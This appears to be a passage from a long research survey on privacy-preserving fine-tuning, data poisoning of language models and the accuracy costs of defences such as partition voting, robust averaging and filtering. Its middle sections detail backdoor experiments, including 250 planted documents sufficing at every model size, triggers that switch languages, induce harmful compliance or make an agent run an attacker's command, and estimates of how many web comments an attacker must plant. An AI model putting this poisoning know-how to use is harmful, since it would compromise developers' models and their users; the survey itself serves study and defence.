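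With these improvements, fine-tuning with either method made a 350-million-parameter model better at predicting news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. That makes private fine-tuning worthwhile, but improving on the original model is a lower standard than matching ordinary fine-tuning. The privacy figures assume random sampling, whereas the experiments shuffled the data, so Charles and colleagues warn against treating the figures as guarantees for sensitive data.

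Adding people would reduce the accuracy lost to privacy more than collecting more text from each person. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* proves that, for several kinds of learning problem, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n and 1/√m, where n is the number of people and m is the number of examples from each. A hundred times as many examples per person would cut the loss to a tenth, while a hundred times as many people would cut it to a hundredth. A global company can collect data from more people, but a single hospital usually can't.

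### Generating synthetic text

An organisation can also fine-tune a model with DP on its real documents and have the model write artificial ones. Anyone can then train on the artificial documents without further loss of privacy. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Yue and colleagues with GPT-2 and Yelp reviews. Classifiers trained on text from the largest private model were nearly as accurate as those trained on text from the non-private version. Without DP, the model reproduced secrets planted in its training data 80% of the time.

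This approach requires somebody to feed the real documents to the model, which regulations or contracts may forbid. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, train a generator that never sees them:

1. The generator, a model with 3 billion parameters, writes a batch of s documents from prompts that contain only public information, such as likely topics.
2. On the data owner's side, a second model measures how similar each new document is to every private one. It caps each similarity at a threshold c.
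3. The data owner adds up the similarities for each new document, adds noise with standard deviation σc√s, and divides by the number of private documents.
4. The generator receives only these noisy scores and learns to write documents that score higher. Documents that ignore their prompt score zero, which discourages the generator from finding tricks that raise the similarity score.

The noise hides any single private document because clipping limits that document's effect to c on each of the s sums, and so to c√s on the whole list. DP-SGD clips gradients for the same reason.

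Xu and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, news articles, chat logs and meeting transcripts. They trained small language models on the synthetic text and measured how well these models predicted the real text. They report better results than Aug-PE, an earlier method that uses similar scores to guide a generator but never trains it. They also report closing the gap between Aug-PE and private fine-tuning on the real documents. But all four datasets are public, and at least three contain only text that predates the generator's 2024 release, so the generator may have seen some of it in pretraining.

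### Where the trade-off remains

Public data reduces how much a model must learn from private data, so privacy can come with little loss of accuracy on tasks such as sorting letters. It doesn't change the limits on learning from the private data. If a hospital's records contain the only example of a rare condition, Feldman's bound still applies to a privately fine-tuned model, and synthetic records made with differential privacy can't reliably reveal that example either.

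Pretraining on public data and then fine-tuning on private data with differential privacy (DP) protects only the people in the private data. To protect the people in the pretraining data as well, a developer would have to leave out their text or train on it with DP, and either could reduce accuracy. The method therefore solves the problem for a hospital whose records have never been online, but it doesn't help a woman whose phone number was in a newsletter on the web.

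## Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models need more training text. That makes poisoning harder if an attack requires a fixed fraction of the data, but possibly easier if it requires a fixed number of documents, since the attacker has more places to plant them.

Theorists have mostly measured poisoning as a fraction rather than an absolute amount. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bound on poisoning depends on the ratio of attackers to honest users, so adding honest text dilutes the poison. Experimenters have also used fractions. As Souly and colleagues describe it, a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. The experiment can't show whether the fraction or the absolute amount of poison matters, because both were the same for every model.

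### 250 documents at every size

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each received about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions, and they trained each combination three times.

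The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the phrase, and counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times their share for the largest model. If success had depended on the poisoned fraction of the training data, the largest model would have needed proportionally more documents.

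The experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant. The threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models without the experiment detecting it.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. But the attack needed more examples when they were packed into a few batches. At a low learning rate, with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack took four batches, or about 4,000 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate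 updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. The formula they fitted to these runs is

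success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

for β poisoned examples among n. According to this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about 17% more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. They warn that other formulas could fit just as well. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data, since raising it sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

### Do other experiments agree?

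Two later fine-tuning studies also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the data, but the number needed differed widely between them. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began to work at around 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made the model use a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this study is a weaker test of whether adding clean data dilutes the poison. The number an attacker needs clearly depends on the planted behaviour and the training settings, even if it hardly depends on the amount of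 clean data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used fixed fractions, but their results also allow a comparison by amount. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault, and they measured how much more often the model preferred the favoured name than an unpoisoned model did. The larger models had more training text, so a smaller fraction could contain the same amount of poison:

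| Parameters | Poisoned fraction | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

In one pair of models, similar amounts of poison had similar effects after pretraining, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text. Other pairs match less closely. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. Still, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than the fraction of training text that was poisoned.

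Getting 250 documents into a training set takes many more than 250 attempts. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and passing the pages through an open-source data pipeline. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try around 190,000. They consider this feasible with automation, but they didn't test it on live websites, and companies' private filters may be stricter or looser.

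### Why clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor

A simplified model shows how the number of planted documents could matter while the fraction does not. Suppose a single weight in the model affects its output only when the trigger is present. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they never change this weight. Each poisoned document changes it by ηg/B, where η is the learning rate, g is the document's gradient for that weight and B is the batch size. After one pass over a dataset with k poisoned documents, the weight has moved by

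k · ηg/B.

The total number of documents, N, cancels out because adding clean text reduces the poisoned fraction k/N but increases the number of updates by the same factor.

This model also predicts that a higher learning rate reduces the number of documents an attacker needs, as Souly and colleagues found, though the reduction they measured was less than proportional. Real weights also respond to ordinary text, so clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of documents needed may also stay constant because larger models learn from fewer examples. That might offset some dilution in their main experiment, but it can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the amount of data grew but the model stayed the same.

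Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron exactly. If a fraction π of one class of examples carries the trigger and a false label, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed grows like π^(−1/2) for a model with fixed features, but only like π^(−1/4) for one that learns its own features. If the fraction is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be 10 times stronger for the model with fixed features and about 3 times stronger for the one that learns them. This helps to explain why neural networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so only the fraction of poisoned examples can matter, and a trigger of fixed strength would eventually stop working as that fraction shrinks.

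*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and some neural networks. The attacker needs to know only broad properties of the clean data, such as its size. Earlier proofs guaranteed a successful backdoor only if the attacker poisoned a large fraction of the data.

### What this means for the impossibility argument

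El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem would hardly have predicted these attacks. For f attackers among N contributors whose vectors have a length of up to Δ, the minimum error is fΔ/(N − f). Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents in the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model, which amounts to about 155 million documents of that length. If we treat each document as a contributor and, like El-Mhamdi and colleagues, let Δ grow like the square root of the number of parameters, Δ is about 114,000 and the minimum error is about 0.18. The minimum error in their own example is 1,000.

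Even an error this small can be enough for a backdoor, and it barely affects average accuracy. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time lowers average accuracy by at most a millionth. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests, and no score changed by more than one percentage point.

General damage to a model depends on the fraction of its training data that is poisoned, as theorists usually assume. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned fraction ε, the harm on clean text grows like ε². Cutting the fraction to a tenth would then cut the harm to a hundredth. In their language models, the harm also shrank with the fraction but followed a different power of ε, which they attribute to rare,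 extreme examples in the data. Both the exponent and the coefficient were higher for larger models, which would therefore suffer more from heavy poisoning but possibly less from light poisoning.

The 250-document result therefore supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues' conclusion that large models trained on public text are unsafe, but not their reason for it. It also undermines the hope that a fixed number of attackers will become harmless as more honest people contribute. But a backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one, so there would be a trade-off between security and accuracy only if the defence made the model less accurate.

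### Can attackers take over a large model completely?

Hoang, one of El-Mhamdi's co-authors, studies a more ambitious attack. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, considers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned examples. To resist the poison, the trainer replaces the average gradient with the geometric median or with a clipped mean, which clips each gradient as DP-SGD does. The theorem is that if

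D ≥ 169 · H²/P²,

then for almost any honest dataset, attackers can choose their examples so that training stops at whatever model they like. If there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. With 1,000 for each, it is 169 million.

Larger models can be easier to poison because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. At the model the attackers have chosen, each honest example pulls the parameters in a different direction, and these pulls mostly cancel. If each pull has length 1, the combined pull of H honest examples has length at most about 13H/√D, where D is the number of parameters. For 1.69 million parameters, that is H/100, so one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones can hold the model in place. With more parameters, the honest pulls cancel more completely and fewer attackers are enough. The theorem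 guarantees that training stays at the chosen model once it gets there, but not that it will get there from any starting point.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The honest inputs are independent and have no preferred direction.
- The attackers choose both the inputs and the labels of their examples.
- The model has at least 1,024 parameters.
- The number of honest examples is at least 6,272 · D · ln D.

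Language models don't meet the last condition. It requires about 150 billion honest examples even for a model with 1.69 million parameters, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for one with 13 billion. Hoang also gives a version for smaller datasets, in which the attackers need at least 728 · √(H · ln D) examples. For the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, that would be about 44 million documents, more than a quarter of the total.

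The condition on direction is also doubtful, since Li and colleagues found that a language model's useful gradients were concentrated in a few directions. Honest gradients that share directions reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Hoang acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, where attackers may also be unable to find an example that produces the gradient they want. An informal estimate in the paper multiplies the threshold by the number of possible answers. For a model choosing among 100,000 tokens, this would raise the threshold from 1.69 million parameters to about 170 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

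Under Hoang's theorem, larger models are more vulnerable only if attackers control a fixed fraction of the data. In that case, the threshold stays the same no matter how much data is collected, and models grow past it. If attackers plant a fixed number of documents, the threshold rises with the square of the amount of honest data. With 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, the threshold would be about 65 trillion parameters. The theorem therefore can't explain why Souly and colleagues' attack worked.

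Hoang's experiments suggest that extra parameters can be harmful under attack. As the models grew, their error first fell and then rose, and the best size was smaller when there was more poison. In one linear regression with 5,000 honest examples, two poisoned ones did severe damage even with a robust averaging method. Tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing showed the same pattern with at most 1% poison. In all these tests, the attackers supplied false gradients directly. For linear regression, an attacker can produce any gradient with a suitable poisoned example, but this may not be true of the image classifiers.

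### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Developers train a language model further before releasing it, which can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples removed the harmful-compliance backdoor almost completely.

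Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less than 30% of the time, and 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. Safety training might counteract harmful compliance in the same way. But a developer who doesn't know what behaviour an attacker has planted can't choose examples to contradict it.

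Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later training, while those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. In another 2024 study, Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues hadn't tested whether backdoors survive realistic training after pretraining, and they note that more complicated behaviours might require more poison.

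In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made the finished model run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. After pretraining, the poisoned models' general test scores were within a point of those of unpoisoned models.

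Only the size of the model changed here, so the result is direct evidence that larger models can be easier to poison. But Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, and 0.1% of the data is equivalent to about 60,000 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poison was 0.0005% of the data, which is close to 250 of those documents.

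Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern. At the highest poison level, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift towards the favoured company after instruction tuning, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. The remaining effects in the large models were small and didn't increase steadily with the amount of poison, so some may be noise.

One possible explanation is that a preference between two companies affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary instruction tuning can change it. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, so clean training has less chance to correct it. Larger models might therefore learn more from clean instructions and also better retain a backdoor that those instructions never activate. To test this, researchers would need to plant both kinds of poison in the same models, preferably larger ones, since neither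 group pretrained a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

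## What defences against poisoning cost in accuracy

Splitting the training data into many parts gives the strongest guarantees against poisoning, but it also reduces accuracy the most. Weaker defences can leave accuracy almost unchanged, though attackers who know about them may get past them.

### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the certified defence described earlier, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote. The guarantee covers removed items as well as added ones, and the number of changes it can withstand is half the winner's lead. (The limit is slightly lower if the runner-up would win a tie.)

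The developer doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. If the training set already contains 50 poisoned items and the lead is large enough to withstand 50 changes, the answer must be the one that the clean data would have given. This holds even for a prompt with a backdoor trigger, because the models vote on that prompt.

With k parts, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 changes, and each model learns from only 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. "Protection" in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test images still have an answer that is both correct and guaranteed:

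| Images | Parts | Protection | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Photographs | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

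The method works well for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For photographs and traffic signs, using more parts reduced the protection because the small models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

On a harder task, even a tiny amount of protection greatly reduces accuracy. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model trained on all of them was right 52.5% of the time. When the pictures were split into three parts and a model trained on each part voted, accuracy fell to 35.9%. That split can protect against at most one poisoned picture. With 16 parts, which can protect against at most eight, accuracy fell to 18.3%. One model trained on a sixteenth of the pictures was right 10.9% of the time, so voting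 made up for little of the lost data.

Some of that loss may come from the experiment's settings. Wang and Feizi gave each small model a narrower network to save computation, and every model made 20 passes over its own part, so the small models probably made far fewer updates. The loss was also much smaller when the models had 100 guesses for each picture. Accuracy then fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 parts.

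Partitioning reduces accuracy much less when the attacker can change only the labels. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, then gave each model the labels for its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right 89.0% of the time and could withstand 392 changed labels. But someone who plants web pages controls the text itself, so a language model's developer can't assume that the unlabelled data are safe. The 2022 paper *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* strengthens the guarantee without that assumption by using each item to train several models, but each model still learns from only a fraction of the data.

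### Voting among language models

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the data are split into parts and a model trained on each part votes, the winning answer must lead by about 501 votes to be guaranteed against 250 planted documents. That takes 501 parts even if every model agrees, which leaves about 520 million tokens in each part. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, each part is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about a fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2, while the undivided data were enough for a model with 13 billion.

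Each of the 501 small models is trained on so little text that none of them is any good. Their combined vote might be somewhat better than the individual models, but on ImageNet, voting remained far less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. The small models have about 13 billion parameters in total, so running all of them takes roughly as much computation as running the single large model. Training them takes only about 1/500 as much, because each sees so little text.

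Language models also rarely all predict the same next word, since many words can continue a sentence. If the most popular next word gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, the developer needs about 1,250 parts of 208 million tokens each to get the guarantee. If the split is 30% to 25%, the developer needs about 10,000 parts of 26 million tokens each, and the predictions of models trained on so little text would probably vary even more.

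The guarantee also can't cover answers that depend on only a few pages. If no 250 changes can alter an answer, deleting 250 honest pages can't alter it either. Suppose only 200 web pages mention the capital of a small medieval kingdom. Any guaranteed answer about it would be the same without those pages, so it can be right only if the models could have worked it out from other text. The vote might still produce the right capital, but without the guarantee.

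### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A cleverer defence might lose less accuracy than voting. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much any defence could achieve. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular question reliably. Given N examples, no defence can then guarantee a reliable answer if the attacker may poison more than about

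N/n

of them. "About" means up to a constant factor, and the attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples.

Suppose one page in a million mentions the medieval capital, which is either Arlen or Brode. A learner needs about a million pages to find out which, because a much smaller sample probably won't mention the capital at all, so n is about a million. A training set the size of Souly and colleagues' largest, with about 155 million documents, would contain about 155 mentions, which is N/n. An attacker who rewrites all of them can make a world where the capital is Arlen look exactly like one where it is Brode. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning for any two possible worlds. The more alike the worlds are, the more clean data a learner needs to tell them apart, and the less an attacker must change to make them look identical.

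The conjecture has been proved for three artificial tasks: matching groups of examples to labels, sorting points into Gaussian clusters, and instance memorization. The last is the closest to learning rare facts. It consists of m questions with unrelated answers, so knowing one answer doesn't help with another. A learner needs on the order of m examples, and poisoning about one example in m defeats every defence. This means an attacker can overturn a fact by planting about as many false pages as there are true ones, so a single page is enough for a fact that appears once.

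The conjecture is much more encouraging for common knowledge. If a model could learn basic English grammar from 10,000 documents, some defence might protect that knowledge against roughly 15,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of 155 million. That number would grow with the dataset, so a developer could make grammar harder to attack by collecting more text. Rare facts in the new text would still have hardly any protection.

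If the conjecture is true, voting is also close to the best possible defence. If a model needs n examples to answer reliably, the developer can divide N examples into N/n parts and train a model on each, and the vote will withstand a number of changes proportional to N/n. On ImageNet, accuracy fell sharply even with three parts, so the learner needed more than a third of the pictures to match its original accuracy. Large language models have the same problem, because developers usually make a model larger when they have more text. The best model for a given dataset therefore needs most of that dataset to reach its full accuracy, which leaves little spare data for protection against poisoning.

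At least part of the loss of accuracy comes from learning algorithms that use data inefficiently, so better ones would reduce it. Wang and colleagues trained their small models on automatically altered copies of each picture as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the models did about as well with half as much data, so the developer could split the data into twice as many parts. This doubled the certified protection without reducing accuracy, and on traffic signs the protection tripled.

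The conjecture considers one question at a time, so it fits an attacker who wants to change one particular answer. It may overstate the power of an attacker who wants to lower accuracy on everything. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that such an attacker may need different poison for different questions. The protection figures in Levine and Feizi's table have the same limitation, because the calculation allows the attacker to use the whole budget on each test image separately.

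### Certified fine-tuning

A pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples, so partitioning the data should reduce accuracy less in fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tested this on a one-billion-parameter model that had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each part.

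The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the vote's choice. That is almost the maximum of 250, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we can't tell how much the defence lowered accuracy. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would avoid the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median protection to 163 examples.

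For longer answers, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability (keeping every word the same) and validity (preventing a particular harmful answer). Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of some cleaning advice. "You" gets 40 votes, "To" gets 35, "Mix" gets 7, and the rest go to other words. An attacker who can change three votes can replace "You" with "To", which does no harm. But making "Mix" win requires changing 21 votes, because it has to overtake both leading words.

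This makes validity much easier to guarantee. In a test with 20 parts and data on which answers people prefer, ordinary voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. Even against nine, the models provably avoided continuing a given harmful answer for eight or nine tokens on average.

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers. The vote still reduced the attack's success rate, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. A vote suppresses any behaviour that most of the models show less than half the time, which may explain much of the reduction. But the 20 models also had less time to learn the backdoor, because each trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model in the comparison.

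The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies of the tool-choosing model start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted through that model's pretraining text would be in every copy. Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. No published work appears to have measured how much accuracy certified partitioning loses when developers pretrain a language model from scratch.

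### Robust averaging when honest contributors differ

A developer can avoid splitting the data by training one model and replacing the average gradient with a robust one. This doesn't guarantee individual answers, but it can limit how far attackers move each update. When honest contributors have similar data, it hardly reduces accuracy. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that it can be costly when they don't. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may send anything at all.)

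If about half the contributors send +1 and the others send −1, the true average is close to 0. A median returns +1 or −1, and so ignores half the contributors although nobody has attacked. Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained digit classifiers on several machines with different kinds of data. In one experiment there were no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of the 25 machines were malicious and copied the gradients of one honest machine, which gave its data too much weight. The table shows test accuracy:

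| Way of combining gradients | No attackers | Copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum (the vector closest to its neighbours) | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each coordinate | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When the machines had similar data, every method scored above 97% without attackers and above 90% under the copying attack. When their data differed, the first three robust methods were less accurate than the ordinary average, even under attack. The ordinary average is still unsafe, because a single machine can ruin it by sending an enormous vector. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each vector can pull it. It did almost as well as the ordinary average in both experiments, so the accuracy lost by the other methods was avoidable.

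As in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem, however, some error is unavoidable. Let δ be the fraction of attackers and ρ² the average squared distance between two honest vectors. The best guarantee that any method can give for the squared error is on the order of

δρ².

If honest contributors' vectors are typically 10 apart and 10% of all contributors are malicious, the error is around 3. The squared error doubles if the number of malicious contributors doubles, and quadruples if the honest contributors' vectors are twice as far apart.

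Karimireddy and colleagues reach this limit by first sorting the vectors at random into small buckets and averaging each bucket. The averages resemble each other more than the original vectors do, so a median is less likely to leave out any machine's contribution. But one attacker can contaminate a whole bucket. If five of 25 machines are attackers, they could contaminate five of the 13 buckets when buckets hold two vectors, and five of nine, a majority, when buckets hold three. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random sorting makes the vectors more alike only on average, so attackers can do most damage in the rounds where it doesn't.

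Even the best method may therefore fail to reach the best model. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves this for training methods that rely on a robust average, by constructing two problems that have different solutions but that the method cannot distinguish. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an exception for models with enough parameters to fit everybody's data. Once such a model does so, the honest participants' gradients are all zero, so attackers have no disagreement to exploit. A language model trained on most of its text only a few times is unlikely to reach that point.

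The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues can do better than δρ² when honest gradients differ a little in many directions, because its error depends only on the direction with the most variation. But Karimireddy and colleagues consider existing training methods of this kind infeasible for large models, because their computing time grows with the square of the number of parameters. Hoang suggests the simpler remedy of training a model with fewer parameters, which gives attackers fewer directions to exploit but also leaves the model unable to use some of its input.

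None of these results cover backdoors. Karimireddy and colleagues study only overall accuracy and call backdoor attacks on heterogeneous data a challenging open problem. A developer could therefore lose accuracy by using robust averaging and still have a model that responds to an attacker's trigger.

### Filtering and repair

Most practical defences have no certificate. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into those that remove suspicious data before training, those that reduce its influence during training, and those that find or remove backdoors afterwards.

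In principle, filtering could reduce accuracy very little. A filter that caught 90% of planted documents and mistakenly removed 1% of legitimate ones would remove about 1.5 million legitimate documents from the 155 million in our example, too few to make much difference to average accuracy. Only about 25 of 250 planted documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. An attacker would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through. However, the legitimate documents removed are likely to be unusual ones, so much of the accuracy loss would be on rare dialects, odd formats and obscure subjects.

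Keeping the 90% is difficult once attackers know about the filter. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a poisoning attack on fine-tuning that can survive defences that inspect or alter the data. The experiments covered GPT-4.1 and three other models. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, but only if the defender had enough trusted data. A filter's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

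A developer can alter every item slightly, instead of removing suspicious ones, in the hope of destroying whatever the attacker hid in it. One method does this with generative models and needs no knowledge of the attack. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, describes it as more practical for curated fine-tuning sets than for a whole pretraining collection, which would take far more work to process.

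Repairing a finished model usually means training it further on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the model's training period. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed it completely, but the review cites evidence that this approach doesn't work against every attack. Showing the model correct examples in the prompt also helped against some attacks and requires no further training.

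Developers already fine-tune their models for other reasons, so this kind of repair may not reduce accuracy any further. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the repair has worked.

### Checking where the text came from

A developer can also decide which data to trust before examining its content. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues which concluded that attackers could feasibly tamper with the web pages used for pretraining. For example, when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker could change a page after someone compiles the list but before a developer downloads the page. To detect such changes, whoever compiles the list can publish a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if anything on the page does. The developer then discards every page that no longer matches its hash.

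Discarding web pages whose hashes have changed since the dataset was compiled adds no noise to training, and each remaining document has its full influence on the model. But it also removes harmless pages, since many change for innocent reasons, such as a new advertisement or a corrected spelling. Hashes also can't help if a page was already malicious when the dataset was compiled.

To deal with that, the developer could use only sources with some record of reliability. Suppose this left a tenth of the 260 billion tokens. Under the usual rule, 26 billion tokens are enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a large sacrifice from the 13 billion that the full set would support. But that is still 50 times as much text as each model would get in a certified vote among 501 models. Knowing the source might also get around the limit for rare facts, because the proof about instance memorization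 assumes that true and false pages look alike apart from their answers. A learner that gives more weight to a national archive than to an anonymous post could still learn the right capital even if the false pages outnumber the true ones.

Trusted sites can still carry untrusted text, such as the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation. Checking who owns a site wouldn't catch such text. But so few of the pages had comments that a developer could delete every comment section and lose very little.

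## Do privacy and poisoning robustness help or hinder each other?

Privacy and poisoning robustness both limit how much a few training examples can affect a model, so a developer who wants both might hope to lose accuracy only once. Private training by itself gives some protection against poisoning, but at the usual privacy budgets the guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned documents. In theory, a robust method can be made private without much more data, at least for simple statistical problems. The two protections conflict mainly when the people who supply the data don't trust whoever trains the model.

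### What differential privacy guarantees against poisoning

Suppose an attacker wants a model to behave in some way, and training on clean data would produce that behaviour by chance with probability p. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that if the attacker adds, removes or alters k items, and training is differentially private with δ = 0, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

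e^(kε) · p.

This limit follows from the group privacy rule and grows exponentially with k. If p is one in a million and ε = 2, six poisoned documents can raise the chance to at most 16%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out an attack that succeeds every time. With the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, the factor is e^500, or about 10^217, so the limit gives no protection.

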